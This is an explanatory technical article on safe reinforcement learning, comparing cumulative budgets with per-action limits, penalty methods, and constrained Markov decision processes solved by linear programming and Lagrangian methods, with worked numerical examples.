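# Penalties, Cumulative Budgets and Per-Action Limits in Reinforcement Learning

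## How does a budget on the total differ from a limit on each action?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. Some of these systems can do damage, and many use up resources such as fuel, battery charge, money or computing time. Whoever deploys one will usually want to cap that use. The cap can apply to the total over a whole run of the task or to each action separately, and a system that stays within one kind of cap can exceed the other.

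In the standard account of reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, it observes the state of the environment, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in each state. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reinforcement learning for problems where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not, such as chess. An episode is one complete run of the task, and its number of steps, H, is the horizon. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards over an episode, averaged over chance events in the environment and the policy's own random choices.

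This scheme does not limit what the agent uses up, so researchers record a second number at each step, the cost, which is the amount of a limited resource the action uses or the amount of harm it does. A designer can subtract the cost from the reward as a penalty, but the requirements below keep it separate and bound it.

A grid battery has both kinds of bound. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives every storage system two basic ratings: power capacity, the most electricity it can deliver at any instant, in watts, and energy capacity, the total it can store or discharge, in watt-hours. In an example from Penn State's *10.2 Key Metrics and Definitions for Energy Storage*, a 60-megawatt battery with four hours of storage holds 60 × 4 = 240 megawatt-hours. Neither rating replaces the other, and a storage optimiser from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) imposes both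 on every schedule it computes.

Language-model agents can also have both a total budget and a per-action limit. Such an agent works through many turns, generating text, calling tools and reading the results, all of which uses tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that budget-aware training has mostly controlled the length of a single generation, while an agent has to share one budget across all its turns. A sample request in Anthropic's *Task budgets* sets a total of 64,000 tokens for the whole loop of thinking, tool calls, tool results and output, and a "max_tokens" value of 128,000. According to a developer's guide by baeseokjae, *claude code task budgets guide 2026*, max_tokens is a hard ceiling on the output of each request, while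 the task budget is only advisory. A single response could therefore use twice the whole task budget before reaching its ceiling.

### Five ways to state a limit

c(t) is the cost of step t, and C(k) is the total cost of the first k steps, so C(H) is the total for the episode. B is the cumulative budget, and ℓ is the per-action limit. E[…] is an expected value, and P(…) is a probability.

An expected cumulative budget bounds the average total:

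E[C(H)] ≤ B

The average covers all the episodes the policy could produce, so low-cost episodes can offset a high-cost one. Most authors use the term constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) for a problem with this bound, in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions to maximise reward while keeping expected cumulative cost under a threshold. ("Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.) *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the formulation's popularity to convenience, since the expected sum of costs has the same mathematical structure as the expected sum of rewards and largely the same methods work for both.

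A chance constraint bounds how often the total exceeds the budget:

P(C(H) > B) ≤ δ

Here δ is a small number such as 0.05. The size of a breach does not affect whether the constraint is met. Control theorists often write the constraint over a set of unsafe states instead, and require the probability of entering any of them during the episode to be at most δ.

A cumulative budget met with probability one leaves no such allowance:

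P(C(H) ≤ B) = 1

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez illustrate cumulative limits with an electric car, which must use less energy before the next charging station than its battery holds. A car that met this limit only on average could still run out of charge on some trips. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about Mars rovers in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. One violation may end a rover's mission, and engineers want safety at least with high probability.

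An anytime constraint applies the budget to the running total at every step as well as at the end:

P(C(k) ≤ B for every k from 1 to H) = 1

McMahan and Zhu (2023) first formally studied this requirement in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the cost of a road is the fuel a vehicle burns on it, the budget is the capacity of the tank, and a refuelling stop has a negative cost. They write that a car "cannot run on expected or future gas", so it must have enough fuel at every point in the trip.

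A per-action limit contains no sum at all:

P(c(t) ≤ ℓ for every t from 1 to H) = 1

*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) notes that when a limit is enforced at every step, a violation "cannot be amortized against good behavior elsewhere in the episode".

Some papers use a similar name for a weaker requirement. *MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training robot hands, defines its state-wise constraint as a bound on the expected cost of each step. An individual action can exceed that bound if other possible outcomes at the same step fall far enough below it. The survey by Wachi, Shen and Sui lists the expected and probability-one versions as separate problems. Readers who see the phrase "per-step constraint" have to check the formula to tell which version it means.

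### Which requirement implies which

An anytime constraint always implies the probability-one budget, because it covers every step, including the last. If no cost is negative, the converse also holds, because the running total never falls and its highest value is therefore its last. With negative costs, the total can exceed the budget partway and still finish within it. Suppose a car starts with a full 50-litre tank on a route that burns 60 litres before reaching a pump that would put 20 back. The final total would be 40 litres, within the budget of 50, but the car would run out of fuel ten litres short of the pump. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) accordingly treats expectation, almost-sure (probability-one) and anytime constraints as three separate classical types, though one approximation algorithm covers them all.

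A policy that meets the budget with probability one also meets it on average and satisfies the chance constraint for every δ. Neither of these weaker requirements guarantees that a policy always meets the budget, and neither implies the other. Suppose B is 20. A policy that spends 21 in 95% of episodes and nothing in the rest averages 19.95, so it satisfies the expected budget but exceeds B in 95% of episodes. A policy that spends 20 in 95% of episodes and 50 in the rest satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, but averages 21.5. McMahan and Zhu prove more generally that policies that are optimal under expectation or chance constraints can violate an anytime constraint by an arbitrary amount. They also show that solving the same problem with a smaller budget until the breaches stop can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one available.

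Tightening the limit on an expected total gives some protection against large totals. For non-negative costs, Markov's inequality guarantees that if the average total is at most δB, the probability of reaching B is at most δ. With B = 20 and δ = 0.05, the average would have to be at most 1. A similar bound applies to visits to unsafe states. The probability of at least one visit cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of a visit at each step, which is the expected number of visits, so capping the expected number at δ also caps the probability at δ. The survey calls this a conservative approximation because it also excludes some policies that satisfy the chance constraint.

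### How B, H and ℓ fit together

If every action costs at most ℓ, then H actions cost at most Hℓ. If costs are non-negative, a budget of B on the total guarantees only that no single action costs more than B, since no other action can offset the excess. McMahan and Zhu use both facts to identify when a budget matters. When H times the largest possible cost is at most B, every policy is feasible and the constraint has no effect. When all costs have the same sign, a feasible policy never incurs a single cost larger than the budget. In the driving example, this means it never takes a road that needs more than a full tank of fuel.

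A policy can satisfy either the total budget or the per-action limit while violating the other. With ten steps, a total budget of 20 and a per-action limit of 3, using 3 at every step stays within the limit but brings the total to 30. Using all 20 on one step stays within the budget but exceeds the limit by 17.

Setting ℓ = B/H ensures that any policy within the per-action limit also stays within the budget, though not the reverse, since H actions of at most B/H add up to at most B. Zhou and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for discounted costs, where each step counts for γ times the one before, with γ slightly below 1. The weights 1, γ, γ², ... add up to 1/(1−γ), which takes the place of H, so the state-wise threshold must be at most (1−γ) times the cumulative one. They train with γ = 0.998 and a cumulative threshold of 35, which would require a state-wise threshold of 0.07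 or lower, but they set it to 1. Satisfying the state-wise threshold therefore does not guarantee the cumulative bound, and they note that in general the two sets of acceptable policies are "not necessarily nested".

In experiments on two simulated hand-control tasks, they trained a variant of the method that corrected only for cumulative cost. This variant kept the cost per episode under control but generally broke the state-wise limit more often than the full method did. Brief violations add little to an episode's total, so they have little effect on a correction based on that total.

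Splitting the budget evenly across time steps is safe, but it is wasteful when the need for the resource is uneven. If the 240 megawatt-hours of the Penn State battery are spread over a day, the limit becomes 10 megawatts in each hour. The battery then can't run out early, but it also can't deliver 60 megawatts through a four-hour evening peak, which would use the same total energy. EIA defines a battery's duration as its energy capacity divided by its power capacity, or B/ℓ, which is how long it can run at full power before it is empty. If the duration is at least as long as the horizon, the per-action limit alone protects the total. With a duration of four hours and a horizon of 24, the operator has to watch both the power limit and the remaining energy.

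There is one exact way to turn a total into a limit on each action, and it involves a limit that moves. Wachi, Shen and Sui prove that, for non-negative costs, a budget met with probability one is equivalent to requiring at every step that

c(t) ≤ B − C(t−1)

The right-hand side is the remaining budget. It starts at B and falls by whatever the agent uses, so if the agent has used 15 of 20 units, the next action may use at most 5. The equivalence holds because the remaining budget ends at or above zero exactly when no action used more than was left. An expected budget has a counterpart with averages on both sides, but this does not limit the total in any particular episode.

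Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues build on this rewriting to handle cumulative and per-step limits with a single algorithm. In their setup, the agent learns the threshold for a step only when it reaches that step. They also identify the main hazard of a moving limit, which is that an agent can reach a step where every available action exceeds the threshold, for example when the threshold is 0.1 and every action has a cost of 0.5. They use an emergency stop that resets the environment before the breach. McMahan and Zhu's analysis contains a simpler solution for problems where a zero-cost action is available at every step. In these problems, an agent that checks each action against its running total always has an allowed action left.

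### A small spending problem

An example small enough to check by hand makes the differences easier to follow. An agent acts for ten steps. Each step is independently busy with probability 0.2 and quiet otherwise, and the agent sees which before acting. At each step it can spend 0, 1 or 5 units, and the amount spent is the cost of the action.

| Units spent | Reward in a quiet step | Reward in a busy step |
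| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 |

Using 5 units instead of 1 increases the reward by 7 in a busy step, but the extra 4 units add nothing in a quiet step.

The total budget is 20, and the per-action limit is 2, which is 20 split evenly over ten steps. With no limits, an agent could spend up to 50 in an episode. The per-action limit rules out the 5-unit action, so the agent can spend at most 10 units, half the budget, and earn at most 1 on any busy step. Under the total budget alone, all three actions are available at the start, and an agent that tracks its spending can always stay within 20 because it can spend 0 at any step.

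## Why can a policy trained with a penalty still break a limit?

Engineers often begin with a penalty because the agent still maximises a single number, so any standard training algorithm will work. The designer chooses whether to penalise every unit of cost or only breaches of the limit, and how heavily. Either way, a trained policy can still exceed the limit, and simple arithmetic on the spending problem shows most of the reasons.

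### A penalty is a price

Suppose the designer subtracts λ from the reward for each unit the agent spends. This objective doesn't link one step to the next, so the agent can treat each step separately. In a quiet step, spending 1 unit earns 1 − λ, which is worthwhile if λ is below 1, and spending 5 is always worse. In a busy step, spending 5 units earns 8 − 5λ, which is better than spending nothing if λ is below 1.6 and better than spending 1 unit if λ is below 1.75. The best policy therefore changes only twice as λ rises, at 1 and at 1.6.

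| Price per unit | Quiet step | Busy step | Average cost | Average reward | Episodes over 20 | Episodes with an action over 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 < λ < 1 | spend 1 | spend 5 | 18 | 24 | 32% | 89% |
| 1 < λ < 1.6 | spend 0 | spend 5 | 10 | 16 | 3% | 89% |
| λ > 1.6 | spend 0 | spend 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a penalty below 1 per unit spent, the agent spends an average of 10 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5) = 18 units per episode, which is under the budget of 20. But it spends 10 units plus 4 for every busy step, so the 32% of episodes with three or more busy steps go over budget, using at least 22 units. In 89% of episodes at least one step is busy, and the agent then takes a 5-unit action, well above the per-action limit of 2. Raising the penalty above 1 stops the 1-unit purchases, which were within that limit, but the 5-unit purchases continue until the penalty exceeds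 1.6, when all spending stops.

The best policy under the per-action limit is to spend 1 at every step, for a total reward of 10. No penalty weight produces this policy. On a graph of reward against cost for a busy step, the straight line from spending nothing to spending 5 passes through a reward of 1.6 at a cost of 1, but spending 1 earns only 1. Because spending 1 falls below the line, either spending nothing or spending 5 gives a higher reward after the penalty, whatever the weight. Over a whole episode, spending 1 at every step has the same average cost as the policy in the table's second row and earns 6 less.

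Operations researchers identified this limitation decades ago. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls prices of this kind "fail-safe" because any solution they produce is optimal, but it does not guarantee that they will produce one for every problem. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* shows that, in problems with yes-or-no choices, prices can produce an optimal solution only if it is a corner of the set of possible solutions.

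The same thing happens with continuous choices. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example with one variable, x, between 0 and π/2. The task is to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1, and the answer is the x at which sin x equals ε. If a penalty of c × sin x replaces the constraint, the best x is π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the constraint, and 0 for every c above 1, which meets the constraint but makes cos x as large as possible. At c = 1 the two ends tie, and no value of c makes an x between them the best choice. A designer would need to know the trade-off curve around the limit to tell in advance whether a problem behaves this way, and finding that curve means solving the constrained problem.

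Adding a weighted term to the reward can also fail to enforce a minimum requirement. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. Choosing by coin flip every time meets the requirement. Suppose the agent instead learns from a reward of 1 point for each step at the base and λ points for each step in either region. If λ is below 1, it returns to base at every opportunity and spends only half its time in the two regions combined, when it needs two thirds. If λ is above 1, it enters one region and never leaves. If λ is exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor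 one that meets the requirement.

Even when a suitable λ exists, finding it can take a lot of computation, because λ is not in the units of the limit and each guess takes a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to find a coefficient that removed half of a neural network's parameters, to within one percentage point. In another test, they required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%, and tried 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the other six raised it to 75% or higher. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a coefficient that landed on 70%, and methods that adjust λ during training avoid the search. They also worry about accountability, because raising a stated limit is a visible decision, while lowering a coefficient has the same effect but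 looks like ordinary tuning.

### Low costs offset high ones

A fixed penalty per unit counts every unit equally, so a policy can exceed a limit in one step, episode or task and make up for it by using less in another.

Under the policy for prices below 1, every busy step costs 5, which is over the per-action limit of 2, but the average is only 1.8 per step because quiet steps cost less. Episodes cost 18 on average, but some cost 22 or more. These are partly offset by the 11% of episodes that have no busy steps and cost 10 each.

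Averaging across tasks is harder to notice because the designer may not know which tasks use more of the budget. Suppose the agent handles two equally common kinds of task, and steps are busy 10% of the time in the first kind and 30% in the second. The same policy averages 14 on the first kind and 22 on the second. The overall average is still 18, but the agent exceeds the budget in 7% of episodes of the first kind and 62% of the second.

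Developers of language models face this problem when they train a model to be helpful while limiting harmful responses. Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF for this purpose in 2023. It learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm from human preferences, and limits the average harm over prompts and responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even this average limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for safe responses offsetting unsafe ones. In its experiments, about a third of the responses in each batch were unsafe at the end of training with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under the paper's method. The team behind the rival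 method made this comparison, but the mathematics gives good reason to expect a difference in this direction.

The rival method sets every negative cost to zero before taking the average. Suppose two responses have costs of −3 and 2, where anything above zero is unsafe. Their average is −0.5, which satisfies the usual constraint. With the negative cost set to zero, the average is 1, and it can reach zero only if no response is unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead averages cost over prompts and responses first, then subtracts the threshold and applies a fixed penalty only if the result is positive, so a safe response can still offset an unsafe one. The paper rejects a constraint on every sample because it would require optimising for the worst possible response, which makes training brittle.

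### How large a fine has to be

A designer can also penalize only the actions that exceed the limit, subtracting a fixed amount for each one. In a busy step of the spending problem, a breach earns 8 instead of 1, a gain of 7. With a penalty of 6, the agent breaches in every busy step, because 8 − 6 is more than 1. Any penalty above 7 makes spending 1 at every step the best policy, which no penalty per unit of spending could do. The penalty must exceed the largest gain available from a breach. If a breach in a busy step earned 16, the penalty would have to exceed 15, and an agent facing a penalty of 10 would still gain 5 by breaching.

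This penalty also weights a cost, but a different one, the number of breaches. *FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) shows how to turn a limit on each action into a cumulative constraint by counting breaches and setting the budget for the count to zero. A count can't be negative, so one episode can't compensate for another, and an average of zero means there were no breaches at all.

A single fine for exceeding the total budget has to be larger, because the agent can spend freely for the rest of the episode once it has been fined. Suppose the agent can see what it has spent, and the first five steps are all busy. By the fifth, four 5-unit purchases have used up the budget of 20. Staying within the budget would earn nothing more, while exceeding it would earn 8 immediately and an average of 2.4 in each of the five remaining steps, or 20 in total. A fine of 15 would therefore not prevent this breach.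 Such a run of busy steps is rare, so it is easy to overlook when setting the fine.

Mathematicians call a penalty exact if, above some finite size, it gives the same solutions as the constraint it replaces. The usual form is zero up to the limit and then rises in a straight line. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for testing methods on simulated driving, includes a theorem that the slope is large enough once it reaches the largest optimal multiplier. An optimal multiplier is roughly the extra reward, per unit of loosening, that the agent would gain from a slightly looser limit. A penalty that grows with the square of the excess has no sharp corner at the limit. It is almost flat just above it, so when spending can vary continuously, the best policy usually goes slightly over.

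An exact penalty enforces no more than the constraint it replaces. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar theorem for a limit on expected cumulative cost. A penalty of this kind that applies only when the average exceeds 20 would not penalize the policy with an average of 18, even though 32% of its episodes exceed the budget.

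*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) considers accidents and other failures that a designer can define as a set of forbidden states. It proves that in deterministic systems some finite penalty, whose size depends on the task, always makes the best policy safe wherever safety is possible, and that larger penalties do not make the policy less optimal. It adds that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

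Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give an explicit threshold, also for deterministic systems. They assume that once failure is inevitable, it arrives within H* steps, and they charge C at every step after it. At best, an unsafe action earns the maximum reward, r_max, for H* steps and then −C forever. At worst, a safe one earns the minimum, r_min, forever. With a discount factor of γ per step, the safe action is better whenever

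C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, C must exceed 0.106 for H* = 10 and 1.73 for H* = 100. The longer delay makes the required penalty about 16 times larger, because the agent collects rewards for longer before it fails and discounts the penalty more heavily.

Randomness also raises the threshold. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. In the simplest version of one example, the safe route takes two steps at −1 each and the unsafe state is one step away, so the agent heads for the unsafe state unless the penalty there exceeds 2. The paper's general formula sets the penalty at the range of possible rewards times D/C. D is the longest time an episode can take on average, and C (not the charge above) measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending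 safely. C is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as outcomes become more random, so the required penalty grows without bound. The guarantee also weakens, because a "safe" policy here is one that minimises the probability of failure, which may still be well above zero. The result covers only unsafe states that end the episode, not a cost that builds up over many steps.

A designer who can tolerate a small chance of a breach can use a general rule to choose the fine. In the spending problem, the best policy within the per-action limit earns 10 and pays no fines, and no policy earns more than 24. A policy that maximises reward minus fines therefore can't pay more than 14 in fines on average, or it would do worse than the compliant one. With a fine of F for each breach, the probability of a breach in an episode is at most 14/F, so a fine of 280 guarantees 5% or less. *Solving Richly Constrained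 Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a bound of this form, in which the required penalty is inversely proportional to the permitted probability. The rule is very cautious, since any fine above 7 already eliminates breaches from the best policy in this problem, which makes 280 about 40 times as large as necessary.

### Why not choose an enormous fine?

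Setting the fine higher than necessary does no harm in theory, but it can make learning much harder. An agent that starts training by choosing among the three amounts at random takes the 5-unit action about 3.3 times per episode, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A fine of 8 therefore adds random variation of about 12 to the episode's return, and a fine of 1,000 adds almost 1,500. An algorithm that learns from episode totals has to detect gains of 1 unit of reward against this noise. The noise fades as breaches become rarer, but by then the agent may have learned to avoid spending altogether.

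Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured this trade-off in a small grid world with a goal and a patch of lava, where a random move replaced the agent's choice 25% of the time. They tried penalties from 0 to 5 for touching the lava. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones took longer to learn from. Massiani and colleagues likewise warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes a related problem, in which multipliers that vary by state may grow towards infinity in the most dangerous states. Hazra and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to get around a pond to reach a rock, but never gets there if its incentive to avoid the water is too strong.

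### A softmax policy never rules anything out

The thresholds above apply to the best possible policy, but training produces a neural network that usually gives every action a nonzero probability. For a finite list of actions, the network computes a score for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so no finite score gives an action zero probability.

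With two actions and a score gap of 5, the policy picks the worse action with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.67%. If that action breaches the limit, a run of 1,000 independent decisions has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one breach. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a gap of about 11.5 for 1,000 decisions and about 18.4 for a million.

Training widens the gap more and more slowly because the expected reward changes with the gap at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the worse action. At p = 0.67%, this rate is about 38 times smaller than at p = 50%.

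Some algorithms also stop the gap from growing beyond a certain point. Soft actor-critic, which Thomas and colleagues build on, gives the agent a bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration. With a finite list of actions, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected future reward and α is the weight on randomness. Suppose α is 1 and the fine in the spending problem is 12, above the threshold of 7. In a busy step, the 5-unit action is worth 8 − 12 = −4 and the 1-unit action is worth 1. The gap is 5, so if these were the only two options, the agent would breach the limit in 0.67% of busy steps even after perfect training.

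*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about language models trained to play chess. Its system gives a fixed penalty for any move outside a permitted list, which the paper describes as a soft constraint that becomes hard only as the penalty goes to infinity. That is true of a softmax policy with a bonus for randomness. Without the bonus, a finite penalty above the threshold makes the optimal policy avoid forbidden moves completely, though a softmax network can only approach that policy.

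### Rare breaches and new situations

An agent learns from a penalty only when a breach occurs. Thomas and colleagues note that model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without predicting what their actions will lead to, must commit some violations before they can learn to avoid them. The most serious violations may be the rarest. In the spending problem, the policy for prices below 1 spends more than 40, twice the budget, only when at least eight steps are busy, which happens about once in 12,800 episodes. More than nine in ten batches of 1,000 episodes would contain no such episode, so a special penalty for them would not affect most updates.

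A learner trained with penalties also makes poor use of its failed attempts. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) consider actions whose validity in a given state is deterministic. One failed attempt is enough to show that an action is invalid in that state, but a penalty mixes this certain information with noisy rewards, and the learner has to average over both. They argue that this mixing is why penalties work poorly for learning which actions are invalid. In their model, validity depends on a linear score with d unknown components, and every attempt reveals the exact score. An algorithm that remembers these results and never repeats a known mistake makes at most d mistakes.

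A policy that stays within its limits in training may still break them afterwards. If the share of busy steps rises from 20% to 50%, the policy learned with a penalty below 1 per unit of cost still spends 5 in each of them. Its average cost rises from 18 to 30, and 95% of episodes exceed the budget. The penalty applied only during training, so nothing makes the agent respond to the change. Training with constraints can fail in the same way. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, concede that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data.

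### When is a penalty enough?

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. For example, an operator who wants to use less electricity but has no particular ceiling in mind can penalize its use. Occasional high use is then acceptable if the reward outweighs the penalty.

A penalty can be enough to enforce a firm limit if the designer penalizes breaches rather than cost in general, and can put a reliable upper bound on what a breach could gain, including gains later in the episode. The penalty also has to be small enough for the agent to learn from. Training must include the situations in which a breach would earn more reward if there were no penalty, and these must still be representative when the system is in use. The deployed system should also take the highest-scoring action instead of sampling from the softmax probabilities.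 This removes the remaining chance of a breach wherever the network ranks a permitted action first, but it does not correct a wrong ranking.

Some practical tasks come close enough to these conditions. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods found policies that met the constraints and did better than an algorithm designed for constrained problems. The per-action limit in the spending problem is even easier to satisfy. With a fine of 8, an agent that learns the correct ranking of actions and always takes the top one spends 1 at every step, and so stays within both the per-action limit and the total budget.

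## What does a constrained Markov decision process guarantee?

A designer who uses a penalty has to guess how much weight to give each unit of cost, and can discover a wrong guess only after training. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer sets a budget for the cost and an algorithm searches for the weight. The solution keeps only the average cost within the budget, and the usual training algorithms may stop at a policy whose average cost exceeds it.

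### Solving a CMDP by counting visits

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) refer readers to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for the theory, and note that linear programming can find an optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities are known. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. Action probabilities can't be the variables, because changing the probability of an action now also changes which states the agent reaches later.

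The solution is to use visit counts. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. The table of these numbers is the occupancy measure. Summed over all states and actions, ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) gives the average reward and ρ(s, a) × c(s, a) gives the average cost.

Only some tables correspond to a policy, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. For every state s′,

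Σ ρ(s′, a) = start(s′) + Σ ρ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

The first sum runs over actions, and the second over all pairs of state and action. Start(s′) is the probability that the episode begins in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. In a task of fixed length, the state includes the step number. In a discounted task, γ multiplies the last term. These equations and the budget make up the linear program. Dividing ρ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s converts the solution into a policy.

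In the spending problem, spending has no effect on which steps are busy, so the equations only require the visits to add up to 8 quiet steps and 2 busy ones. With an expected budget of 14, the solution is:

| Expected steps | Spend 0 | Spend 1 | Spend 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Busy | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The busy purchases give the most reward per unit, so the budget goes to them first. They cost 10 units and earn a reward of 16. The other 4 units pay for 1-unit purchases in half of the quiet steps, which brings the total reward to 20.

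A policy that does not depend on the step number has to randomise to produce this table, spending 1 in each quiet step with probability one half. With a single budget, a solvable linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution that randomises in at most one state. A policy that depends on the step number can avoid randomising here by spending 1 in the quiet steps of the first half and 0 in those of the second.

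The two policies have the same average cost and reward, but 43% of episodes cost more than 14 under the first and 39% under the second. A constraint on the average does not affect that difference. Both policies also spend 5 in every busy step, so they break the per-action limit as often as the penalised policies that made these purchases.

### From a budget to a price

Most practical problems have too many states for a linear program, and the transition probabilities are unknown. Training methods use the Lagrangian instead, which attaches a price λ, the multiplier, to the constraint. If R(π) and C(π) are the average reward and cost of policy π, it is

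L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − B)

For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is the previous section's objective, with a penalty of λ per unit of cost, plus the constant λB, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. Call the maximum d(λ). A policy within the budget has C(π) − B ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. Therefore d(λ) is an upper bound on the best reward available within the budget, and the dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound.

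For the budget of 14, d(λ) is 24 − 4λ for λ up to 1, 16 + 4λ for λ from 1 to 1.6, and 14λ above that. Its lowest value is 20, at λ = 1. This equals the reward from the linear program, so the difference between them, the duality gap, is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because the Lagrangian is not concave in the policy's probabilities, and nonconcave problems can have a positive gap.

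The proof relies on mixing policies. The best policy for a budget of 10 earns 16, and the best for a budget of 18 earns 24. An agent that tossed a coin before each episode to choose between them would average a cost of 14 and a reward of 20. Paternain and colleagues use the convexity of the set of occupancy measures, which means that a single policy can have the same average visits as the mixture. The graph of best reward against budget therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, and at any budget some price matches its slope. In the spending problem, the slope is 1.6 up to a budget of 10, 1 from there to 18, and 0 beyond. The cosine example in the previous section had no suitable price because it required a single value of x. If the solver could randomise between 0 and π/2, that example would have no gap either.

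Slater's condition also limits how high the price can go. If some policy earns R₀ and stays below the budget by a margin φ, its Lagrangian at the optimal price λ* is R₀ + λ*φ, which cannot exceed the best constrained reward R*. Hence

λ* ≤ (R* − R₀)/φ

An agent that never spends earns 0 and is 14 units below the budget, so λ* is at most 20/14, or 1.43. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) gives a bound of the same form, 2/φ, and also tightens the constraint by a small margin in training. Such bounds let a designer cap the multiplier without excluding the correct value.

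### Why the right price can give the wrong policy

At λ = 1, a 1-unit purchase in a quiet step earns exactly what it costs, so the agent is indifferent between making all, none or any share of these purchases. The resulting policies cost from 10 to 18 on average, and all have a Lagrangian of 20. The multiplier is correct, but it doesn't single out the policy that costs 14. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that non-convexity cannot explain the similar tie in their example of an agent visiting two regions, since the duality gap there is zero.

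The tie causes trouble for the standard algorithm, which alternates between two updates. First, it trains a policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost. Then it changes the multiplier in proportion to the excess over the budget, with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − B))

Suppose η is 0.03, λ starts at zero, and training always finds the best policy for the current λ. While λ is below 1, that policy costs 18, which is 4 over the budget, so each update raises λ by 0.12. After eight updates λ is 0.96, and after nine it is 1.08. The best policy now costs 10, so λ falls back to 0.96, and the cycle repeats forever. The policies average a cost of 14 and a reward of 20 over the cycle, but training ends with a policy that is either 4 units over the budget or 4 under. A smaller step size narrows the swings in λ without changing the two policies. One remedy is to save both policies and choose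 between them with a coin toss before each episode.

Paternain and colleagues prove that d(λ) converges in their version of this algorithm, but not that the policy's cost does. In the cycle above, d(λ) alternates between 20.16 and 20.32, within 2% of the correct value, while the policy's cost alternates between 18 and 10.

The theorem also assumes that each round of training gets within a fixed error of the best policy for the current penalty weight. With a neural network, the gap may be positive because the network can't represent every policy exactly. The bound on this gap is proportional to the network's error in reproducing action probabilities, divided by 1 − γ, so γ = 0.99 multiplies the error by 100. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in the literature don't meet the theorem's requirement, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes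 its variance. Such a network can't represent a policy that chooses between two distant actions with equal probability.

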